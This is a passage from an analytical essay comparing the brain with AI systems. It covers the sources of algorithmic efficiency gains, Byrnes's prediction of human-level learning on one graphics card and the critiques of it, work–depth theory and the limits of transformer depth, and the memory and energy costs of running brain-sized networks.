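| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | position on a combined scale of tests | about 6 times | 3.5 years |
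| MIRI, median | a level some model has already reached | 16 times | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, headline | the same | 60 times | 1.5 years |

### Better learning, better data or more scale

The compute needed for training can fall without networks becoming better learners. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that training efficiency improved about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. To find which inventions produced this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same error.

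Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they improved it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The gains from data-saving methods may overlap in the same way.

The rest of the improvement seems to depend on scale. When the researchers trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. Multiplying the 2023 figure by 3.7 for Hoffmann's correction to the balance between parameters and data, and by 2.6 for everything else, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer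 and Hoffmann's correction, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. The extrapolation goes far beyond the transformers tested, which had at most 29 million parameters, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the total considerably.

If the pattern is right, part of the yearly trend comes from spending more money. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs. Their methods would have seemed to improve every year when compared with the LSTM, because larger runs benefit more from the switch, but they wouldn't have improved at all compared with the 2018 transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models can show efficiency growth of 63% a year against one baseline and none against another.

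Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from published sources, though he notes that he has never trained a language model. He estimates that since 2018, improvements to the core learning algorithm other than the transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or by about 30% a year. At that rate, a 500-fold gain would take 24 years.

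He checks this against nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factor for data is large because GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learns from selected educational text. The four numbers are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for a quantity that includes better data. A commenter on an earlier version of Byrnes's essay objects that he leaves out reinforcement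 learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training lets a small model do what a much larger one can't do without it, which is a gain in efficiency in the ordinary sense.

When comparing machines with people, the source of the gains matters more than their total size. Developers now select training text more carefully than anyone selects a child's experience, so gains from better text don't bring machines closer to learning from what a child gets.

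### Why the trend gives no date for human-level learning

Grok 4 took about 500 times as much training compute as a human lifetime at the central estimate. At a threefold fall each year, methods would make up this difference in 5.7 years:

log 500 ÷ log 3 = 5.7

At a sixfold annual fall, it would take 3.5 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that would be early 2029, compared with early 2031 at the threefold rate. The brain's rate of computation is so uncertain that the ratio could also be 5 or 50,000, and the wait at the threefold rate would then be about 1.5 or 10 years.

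But even with the right ratio, the calculation only estimates when a lifetime's worth of compute would be enough to train a model as capable as Grok 4, which falls short of an adult in many ways. Nobody knows how much compute present methods would need to match an adult's abilities, so the calculation can't estimate when a lifetime's worth would be enough for that.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still need far more text than a child hears. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute is a network of about 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, some 14,000 times as many as a twelve-year-old has heard. Data efficiency may be improving more slowly than compute efficiency. Earlier research reviewed by Ho and colleagues found that most of the gains in image recognition came from better use of compute. Game-playing programs are more encouraging, since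 the experience they need to reach a fixed score has halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task.

Some of the savings also depend on models that took much more compute to train. Developers train small models partly on text written by larger ones, so a small model's own training compute leaves out much of the compute needed to produce it. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, those gains may slow when spending slows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future at all.

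### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Byrnes expects a break in the trend. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI will reach human level with one consumer graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away.

He first argues that the brain runs an algorithm that can found companies, invent technologies and go to the Moon, since people do these things without a more capable species assigning them the tasks. He locates most of this algorithm in the cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units that starts out randomly connected. There are dozens of theories of how the units work, but they contradict one another, and none has produced a simulation of practical use.

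He also argues that the algorithm has a fairly simple core, because it has to fit into a small genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The same brain design that evolved on the African savannah later produced farming, science and rockets, so that design can't consist mainly of solutions to particular problems.

But an algorithm with a short description can still need a lot of compute. Solomonoff induction, for example, takes only a few lines to define but needs infinite compute. The core could also combine several ideas, even if its description is short. One commenter points out that a genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations, and that each should have been useful on its own because evolution proceeds by small steps. Byrnes replies that the earlier parts may be useful to an animal without giving an AI any ability that language models lack. On that view, the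 new method would look unimpressive until nearly all the parts were in place.

His third premise is that language models lack this core and won't acquire it from more data or further training. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. Children who grow up without a full language can invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a model that had never seen a grammatical sentence wouldn't start producing them. He doesn't defend the broader prediction, which is the part of his case that new evidence could most easily undermine. Models have improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3 since he wrote. This doesn't refute him, because they had first trained on trillions of tokens, but his premise implies that they shouldn't be getting better at working out new things.

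The low compute figure comes from two estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*: a bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain and a ratio of 20 between an upbringing and a year's work. It doesn't follow from these three premises.

Taken literally, this would take about 25 years on a card that performs 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, because a twenty-year childhood at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Byrnes says "many months". Elsewhere he puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. For GPT-4 that gives 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would still take the card eight years. To get down to months, he needs something like his unsupported discount of 100 for writing the algorithm directly. Applying the full discount to the 25 years gives about three months.

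In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre GPUs and finish in a couple of weeks. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten could complete 2 × 10²² FLOP in a little over three weeks. That much compute would still be tiny by industry standards, so his broader point holds even if one GPU isn't enough.

### Whether history supports a sudden jump

The record of algorithmic progress supports Byrnes in one respect, because it suggests that a single new idea can produce large gains. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one change of architecture produced 72% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, and years of smaller improvements added little. Byrnes also takes the small later gains as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do, and infers that a new approach would mature quickly too.

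The size of the jump is less encouraging. By the same estimate, the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of about 77 at the scale of its day, and developers still needed enormous amounts of text. Byrnes needs a reduction in compute of at least 1,000 times, a similar or larger reduction in data, and a more capable system. He would answer that the existence of brains matters more than the size of past gains.

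Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a better approach may exist, but doubts that the version needing the least compute will come first. He expects early versions to need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime, and expects researchers to run them on the large clusters built for language models. He thinks someone would use the same approach on a far larger machine to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also notes that one could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, though it took many years of research to develop.

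Knoche objects more directly that known factors are enough to explain why people need less data than machines. If so, people's advantage is poor evidence for an undiscovered method that saves both data and compute. Existing methods can occasionally save both, as the training on cellular automata did, but he expects such easy gains to run out. He concludes that training an AGI probably takes at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer graphics card can supply. He is much less sure how much compute running one would take, because a trained model can be far smaller than the system that produced it.

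Byrnes replied that sample efficiency was never his main reason. He infers the low figure from how much computing the brain does, so explaining away people's advantage in data doesn't change it.

The dispute again depends on the brain's FLOP/s, where Byrnes and Knoche are closer than they sound. A thousand of Byrnes's gaming cards would perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is two and a half times the central estimate for a human lifetime and about 1/200 of the compute used to train Grok 4. If Knoche means something like this by his minimum, it is compatible with a learner that needs no more compute than a brain, provided the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or a little more. Neither Byrnes nor Knoche derives the factor of 1,000 that separates them, and Knoche allows that he may lack imagination about other algorithms.

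### Does the brain have a better learning rule?

If a better algorithm exists, it might lie in how the brain decides which synapses to change. Backpropagation solves this problem in a way that has no obvious counterpart in nerve tissue. The error signal has to travel back through connections that mirror the forward ones, and the network has to finish its forward pass before it updates all its layers together.

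Some of the proposed alternatives avoid part of this. In predictive coding, for example, each layer predicts the activity of another and adjusts itself to reduce its local error. But these rules usually require extra work on a computer. Many have to run the network repeatedly before each update or maintain helper networks beside the main one.

Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and spent much of his later career looking for the brain's alternative, but he came to suspect that backpropagation is the better algorithm. In a 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

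Hinton's comparison covers how much knowledge a learner can store in each connection but leaves out how much text it needed, and people need many thousands of times less. A learning rule could be excellent at compressing trillions of words into few parameters and still be poor at learning from a hundred million words, so Hinton's observation and Byrnes's belief in a better algorithm can both be correct.

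Experiments with artificial networks don't settle the matter either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns error signals into parameter changes, changed training efficiency by less than a factor of two. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic of Byrnes notes that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does. The critic takes this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. However, all these networks learn by backpropagation, so we would be just as likely to see similar performance if backpropagation were the bottleneck.

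### Bets on data-efficient learning

Some prominent researchers believe machines could learn from much less data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental problem in the field. He argued that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but not why they reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning method. He also said that neurons may do more computing than researchers think. If they do, an algorithm that needs as little data as the brain could still need a lot of compute.

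His company had raised about $3 billion by then, but he declined to describe the method he has in mind. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that aims to train capable models on far less data, started in January 2026 with $180 million. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found one that relies on reinforcement learning.

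These sums are not evidence that the approach works, because an investor can sensibly back a project that will probably fail if success would pay enough. Published results are more modest. The tenfold data saving in Q Labs' Slowrun required much more compute and was for text prediction with fairly small networks. A company that had found the algorithm Byrnes describes could show it by comparing its method with an ordinary transformer at several sizes and publishing how the error of each falls as data and compute grow. One small demonstration wouldn't settle the question either way, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and grew as compute increased.

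## Parallel and serial computation in theory

Whatever learning algorithm the brain uses, it runs on slow neurons that work in parallel. Computer scientists have a simple theory of how parallelism affects the number of operations in a task. This theory helps us judge whether the brain's parallelism explains why matching it might take so much compute.

### Work, depth and Brent's bound

In the theory of parallel computation, a computation's work is its total number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Zadeh and Santucci (2017) use addition as an example in *CME 323*, the notes for a Stanford course. Adding a million numbers to a running total takes 999,999 additions, and each has to wait for the one before, so the work and the depth are both 999,999. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results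 in pairs, and so on, takes the same amount of work but has a depth of only 20.

Brent's theorem says how long a computation takes on p processors if each does one operation per step:

work/p ≤ time ≤ work/p + depth

We can see why by sorting the operations into levels, so that each operation depends only on earlier levels. A level with m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most one step per level, and the number of levels is the depth. A thousand processors can therefore add a million numbers in pairs in at most about 1,020 steps. If they use a running total, the extra processors don't help. Utrecht University's *Work & Span* points out that the upper bound is at most double the best possible time, since the time also can't be shorter than the depth.

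A single processor can always do what a parallel machine does with the same number of operations, only later. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations in one second. A processor that does 10⁹ operations a second would need:

10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

With 100,000 such processors, Brent's bound is a billion steps plus the depth. If the brain takes a new step every millisecond, one second of its computation has a depth of only 1,000, so the processors can do the same work in just over a second. The brain has a billion times as many synapses as there are processors in this example.

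### How parallel wiring makes up for slow neurons

In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo explains how the brain uses its parallelism. A neuron performs at most about 1,000 basic operations a second, 10 million times fewer than a personal computer. It is also noisy, with a precision of 1 in 100 at best. Yet a tennis player can see a 160-mile-an-hour serve, move into position and return the ball within a few hundred milliseconds.

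Luo's explanation is that each neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others and sends signals to about as many. Different circuits in the retina compute the ball's position, direction and speed at the same time, and the motor cortex then controls the legs, trunk and arms together. Parallel wiring also reduces noise. If 100 neurons carry the same information with independent errors, a neuron that averages their signals cuts the error by a factor of √100, or 10, which improves precision from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

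Because of this averaging, the brain's operation count could overstate how many operations a computer would need for the same work. The brain uses 100 signals to make one number ten times more precise, while a computer can do so by storing about three more bits. No one knows how much of the brain's activity goes into such averaging.

### The 100-step rule

The slowness of neurons might inflate the count in another way. Even if neurons fire 200 times a second, a reaction within half a second allows only about 100 steps in sequence. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out this limit in 1982, and it became known as the 100-step rule.

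Other estimates are similar. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell allows 10 milliseconds for each step, because a group of neurons has to collect a few spikes before passing on a result. That gives a dozen to a hundred steps for tasks lasting 100 milliseconds to a second. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* assumes one-millisecond steps and still finds fewer than 200 in a 300-millisecond reaction, since the signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach a limb.

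The rule limits single reactions. Someone who works on a problem for an hour has time for 360,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, so people can follow long chains of reasoning, though slowly. But perception, movement and quick judgements have to use methods that run many operations in parallel and few in sequence, which may take more operations in total than a fast machine needs.

How much work it could save depends on the task. For adding numbers, the shallow method needs no extra operations. For the lamp puzzle, it needs many more if time is very short. Suppose all 20 switches are in the secret group, so the lamp lights when an odd number of them are on. Combining the switches in pairs gives the answer in five rounds, using 19 operations. Simplified neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, can do it in two rounds. Twenty of them each check whether at least a certain number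 of switches are on, and one more combines their answers. This takes 400 connections into the first layer and 20 into the last, or 420 operations instead of 19.

In this case, cutting the depth from five to two multiplies the work by 22, but a depth of five requires no extra work. A limit of a hundred steps is serious only for problems that can't be split up like this, or for which the method that takes the least work needs many sequential steps.

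### Byrnes's image method

Byrnes put the argument to Cannell in a discussion of *Brain Efficiency*. He imagined a method of processing images that needs far fewer operations than the brain's but requires 1,000 steps in sequence. At Cannell's 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would need ten seconds for each image. Evolution could not have found such a method, so its absence from brains is not evidence that no such method exists.

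Low depth can also require more memory. In another of Byrnes's examples, a programmer who has to calculate a sine in two clock cycles must store a huge table of precomputed values. With ten cycles the table can be much smaller, and with 200 the programmer may not need one. Slow neurons might therefore have increased the number of synapses in the brain as well as the number of operations.

A GPU could run the imagined method in time, but its advantage over neurons is smaller than its clock speed suggests. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Nvidia's A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep the chip busy. In half a second, its clock ticks 700 million times, but it can do only about 110,000 small multiplications in a row, or 5,000 large ones. Even 5,000 steps is 50 times as many as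 the 100-step rule allows.

Byrnes has no example of such an algorithm. He doubts that AI researchers would have found one by now, because they took the idea of neural networks from the brain and might not have thought of it otherwise. He finds it fairly plausible that 1,000 sequential steps aren't very useful for images. He is less sure about reasoning and planning, where he can imagine an AI that combines a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. Language models already do this in a crude way when they write a program and run it on an ordinary processor.

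Some evidence suggests that extra depth can replace a lot of width. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) cites experiments by Kevin Wang and others in which networks learned to control simulated bodies. On the most complex body, a humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. By a rough count, the deeper network had a hundredth as many parameters. But eight layers are far fewer than the steps available to a brain, so the result doesn't show that a brain would gain from having more than 100 steps.

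### Cannell's reply

Cannell agreed that Byrnes had raised a good point and revised his essay to compare how three kinds of machine scale with size. The serial machine carries out one instruction at a time. The parallel machine has many processors but keeps its data in separate memory. The neuromorphic machine, like the brain, stores and processes data in the same place. In the table, d is the machine's width, f its clock rate and c the speed of its signals.

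| Machine | Operations per second, at best | When each operation needs distant data | Effect of doubling the width in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | f | f or c/d, whichever is lower | none, or half as fast |
| Parallel | d² × f | d² × (f or c/d, whichever is lower) | 2 to 4 times as fast |
| Neuromorphic, flat | d² × f | d² × f | 4 times as fast |
| Neuromorphic, solid | d³ × f | d³ × f | 8 times as fast |

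The first two machines are flat because a solid block of fast electronics would overheat. A chip 10 centimetres wide with parts a nanometre across has room for 10¹⁶ parts. A serial chip of that size performs only a few billion operations a second, while a parallel one could in theory perform 10¹⁶ times as many. Enlarging a serial machine's memory can slow it down, because signals have further to travel.

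Brent's bound leaves out the time and energy spent on fetching data. Zadeh and Santucci's model assumes that a processor can read any part of memory in the same short time. Cannell thinks that the serial version of an algorithm usually needs only slightly fewer operations than the parallel one, and that this small advantage disappears once data fetching is counted. For a task that uses a large memory, he expects the best method to be parallel, with the data stored where it is used.

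The reply works well if every thought draws on a large part of what the brain knows. A serial machine that has to read 10¹⁴ stored values at 10⁹ a second needs about 28 hours, whatever algorithm it uses. But a binary search of an alphabetical list of a million names reads only about 20 entries, so it is worth using even if each entry takes a long time to fetch. The brain uses only about one synapse in 20 during half a second, if each synapse passes on an average of 0.1 spikes a second.

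Cannell's comparison also doesn't quite address Byrnes's example. An algorithm with 1,000 sequential steps doesn't have to run on a serial machine, because each step could consist of millions of parallel operations. The scaling argument shows that a machine for thinking should have many processors near its memory, but not that an algorithm with 100 steps would use those processors better than one with 1,000.

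Cannell's second argument is that the brain's circuits are already close to the best possible. Networks trained on natural images learn features much like those in the visual cortex, so evolution and engineering seem to have reached similar solutions separately. Byrnes considers this weak evidence, since engineers began by copying the brain, and both evolution and engineers may have missed something better. Cannell also infers from the speed of human vision that the brain uses close to the minimum depth. Even if it does, a method with minimal depth can need far more than the minimum work, as in the lamp example. Cannell grants that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers, which a computer does in a few quick steps.

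### The limited depth of transformers

Current AI has roughly the opposite problem, because its networks take few steps in sequence even though its chips could run many. A transformer processes all its input tokens together and passes them through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100. A longer problem adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. This makes transformers, unlike LSTMs, quick to train on thousands of chips.

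Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ consists of the problems that threshold units like those in the lamp example can solve in a fixed number of layers for inputs of any length, without the number of units growing unmanageably. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

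Tracking five cups as someone repeatedly shuffles them is probably outside this class. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a mathematical version of this task and notes that most researchers believe no fixed number of layers is enough for shuffle sequences of every length. In practice, though, a fixed number may be enough for very long sequences. Two successive shuffles can be combined into one, so a network could combine them in pairs, as with addition, and track a million shuffles in 20 rounds. A transformer with 100 layers might have enough layers to do this, if training found the method. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs and doesn't rule out success on shorter ones.

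Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if its depth has to grow faster than any power of the logarithm of its size, unless the machine becomes unmanageably large. One example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton with only eight rules. The only known general way to find a cell's state in the thousandth row is to work through the rows in order. Liu and colleagues think that predicting the motion of colliding objects, planning a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. Their serial scaling hypothesis is that AI can't make enough progress on such problems through more parallel computation alone.

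The hypothesis assumes that some problems with fast serial solutions have no fast parallel ones, which is widely believed but unproven. It is also about the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many practical cases may be easier, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

They suggest that shallow networks also need more data. A network without enough depth needs exponentially more parameters to solve a serial problem, and then exponentially more examples to set them. This could explain some of the gap between people and machines. But by the 100-step rule, a transformer with 100 layers has about as many steps in one pass as a person has in a quick reaction. If shallowness alone made learners need more data, people should need as much as transformers do.

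### How written reasoning adds depth

A language model can perform more serial steps than one pass allows by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from the result of the last. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform a computation up to a million layers deep.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps helps a transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups through a shuffle of any length by noting their positions after each move. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an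 ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the length. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised step-by-step computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

The construction needs slight changes to the standard transformer, and it shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and transformers with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

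Adding sequential steps doesn't always add useful depth. Diffusion models, which make most AI images, start from random noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a model can solve only TC⁰ problems even with infinitely many rounds, because a fixed number of rounds already gets close enough to the final result.

Experiments with language models fit the theory. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck that compared two ways of using the same number of tokens on mathematical problems. A model wrote either one long chain of reasoning or several shorter ones and took the most common answer. Both methods took about the same amount of computation, but the long chain had more depth and did better on average over four sets of problems. Another study found that, on a test of advanced science questions, voting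 among answers stopped helping while longer chains kept improving the results. Depth may not be the only reason, since a longer chain also gives the model more chances to notice a mistake.

This way of adding depth takes a lot of computation, because every token requires a pass through the whole network. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, 10,000 tokens take 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates a limit of about 50 tokens a second for a typical large model on an A100. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds. A person has time for about 20,000 steps in that period, far fewer than the model's million layers, but doesn't have to reduce the result of every hundred steps to a single word.

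Some researchers therefore let a transformer pass its internal signals through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing them down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that such a looped network can do any fixed, non-random computation that written reasoning can, in no more rounds than the written reasoning takes tokens. For some problems it needs fewer, since each round updates the signals for every token at once. Those updates also make a round take more compute than writing one token, so using fewer rounds doesn't necessarily mean using fewer FLOP.

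## Memory traffic, energy and brain-like chips

A count of operations leaves out the movement of data. On a computer, moving data to where it is needed can take far more time and energy than the arithmetic, while a synapse already has its data in place. A brain and a computer could therefore use very different amounts of time and energy to perform the same operations.

### Why fetching takes longer than computing

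A GPU keeps most of its data on separate memory chips, because memory is much cheaper per byte when a chip holds nothing else. Each parameter has to travel a few centimetres to the arithmetic units, through a limited number of wires. *Brain Efficiency* points out that if engineers make everything on a chip ten times narrower, a hundred times as many transistors fit on it, but at most ten times as many wires can leave it. Arithmetic has therefore sped up much more than memory has.

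Cannell's ratio of about 1,000 operations for each byte fetched varies with the chip and the precision. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, lists about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. That is about 300 operations per byte, or about 600 with 8-bit numbers.

In the brain, synapse strengths stay in place and only the neurons' outputs have to travel. By Cannell's count, there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than synapses.

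### A brain-sized network on GPUs

Suppose a network has 10¹⁴ parameters of one byte each, one for every synapse, and uses all of them each time it processes an input. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the network needs:

10¹⁴ bytes ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip = 1,250 chips

All the chips can read their own share of the parameters at the same time, which takes:

8 × 10¹⁰ bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second = 24 milliseconds

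At two operations per parameter, the arithmetic takes:

2 × 10¹⁴ operations ÷ (1,250 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 0.16 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. But once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for many copies of the network, each processing different inputs. About 150 copies can share each fetch before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic. Companies that run language models do this when they batch requests from many users.

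The table assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws its full 700 watts. It leaves out cooling and the time the chips need to communicate with one another.

| | One copy alone | 150 copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Time per pass through the network | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Share of time spent on arithmetic | 0.7% | nearly 100% |
| Rent per copy | $2,500 an hour | $17 an hour |
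| Power per copy | 875 kW | 5.8 kW |

Nvidia's newer B200 chip has 180 gigabytes of memory, so the network would fit on about 560 of them. Each chip reads 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so reading the whole network would still take 22 milliseconds, and about 140 copies would have to share each reading to keep the chips busy. Arithmetic speed and memory speed have both more than doubled, leaving the ratio between them much the same.

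Sharing works only while all the copies have the same parameters. A person's synapses change with experience, so 150 people have 150 different brains. If each copy of the network learned this way, the chips would have to store and read a separate set of parameters for each, and most of the saving would disappear. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the shared parameters fixed and storing only a small set of changes for each copy. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a machine that learns as much as a person does.

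A sparse network would avoid much of the traffic. A program that stored all of a neuron's outgoing connections together could fetch them only when that neuron fired. At the low estimate of the brain's activity, the program would read about 10¹³ bytes a second, which three H100s could supply. Holding the network in memory would still take 1,250 H100s, so a single brain-sized mind would be expensive even if it used its memory as sparingly as a brain does.

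### Cannell's energy argument

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell similarly thinks that one GPU of 2021 had enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A developer would therefore need about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run about 1,000 copies of the network. He also calculates that reading the network's roughly 10¹⁵ bits once across three centimetres of wire takes about 3,000 joules. Reading them 100 times a second would therefore take 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times a brain's total power use.

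Cannell's more controversial claim is that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the lowest energy use that physics allows for a computer of its size. He argues that a bit needs considerably more than the minimum energy given by Landauer's principle to survive random heat noise. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use that energy to pass the bit to the next. This gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, close to what wires in real chips use.

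The formula gives about 1 watt for all the brain's wiring, at an average of 10 bits a second. Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming that the larger ones do the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, so there seems to be little room for improvement.

The argument could also explain why the brain is slow. A brain-like machine that took a thousand steps a second would use about 10 watts. If energy use rises in proportion to speed, the same machine would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. On this view, the brain evolved to use its limited energy on a huge, slow memory instead of a small, fast one.

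### What the critics found

Byrnes disputes the energy limit in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He says physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, all the information stored on Earth travels around the sun every year, and this takes almost no energy.

Byrnes argues that wires in chips use so much energy because they operate at the same voltage as the transistors they connect. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit down a wire. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so using about 700 times the necessary voltage takes about 500,000 times the necessary energy, which he rounds to a million.

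To save that energy, engineers would need switches that work at very low voltages, or billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage at each transistor. Byrnes describes several designs that seem physically sound, and researchers have demonstrated some of them in laboratories, but he doesn't expect any of them in commercial chips soon. He regards the match between Cannell's formula and real chips as a coincidence.

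He also rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length, so no part of the wire has to erase an old value and copy a new one from its neighbour. Cannell replied that he regretted calling the limit fundamental, and he now describes it as a trade-off in which wires that use less energy have to be larger or slower.

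Byrnes wrote this after a contest in which Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's essay. The contest drew over a hundred detailed comments. One critic calculated that reliably erasing a bit takes little more energy than Landauer's minimum, whereas Cannell had assumed dozens of times as much. A specialist in low-energy computing, whom Cannell had quoted, later said that erasure methods this efficient exist in theory but generally take longer and need energy for the machinery that controls them. Another critic pointed out that Cannell had calculated a smaller brain's temperature as if it could lose heat only by radiation, although blood cools brains and fans cool chips.

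Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 to each of four critics, including Byrnes. He had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became much more sceptical. He now thinks the tile model is probably invalid, but still finds many of Cannell's points about brain and computer design sensible. He judged the entries as a layman and chose the winners for new and substantial arguments, so the awards are not an expert verdict on the physics.

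Each time a synapse passes on a spike, it releases thousands of molecules and lets thousands of charged particles through the cell membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back. A critic asked how this could be anywhere near the minimum energy. Cannell answered that a precise multiplication needs that many particles, but he granted that a synapse would be extremely wasteful if it did only a single logical AND. Byrnes thinks synapses may mostly do ANDs and ORs, in which case the brain could be far from the limit even if Cannell is right about the physics.

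Processors built with standard transistor technology could also become another 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient, according to an estimate in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). If memory improved as much, each of the 150 copies in the table would need between 6 and 120 watts, a range that includes the brain's 20 watts.

The brain's energy efficiency relative to today's chips depends on its rate of computation, which is disputed. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. An H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 35 times fewer. If the brain's rate is only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the H100 is about three times more efficient than the brain.

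### One card or a thousand

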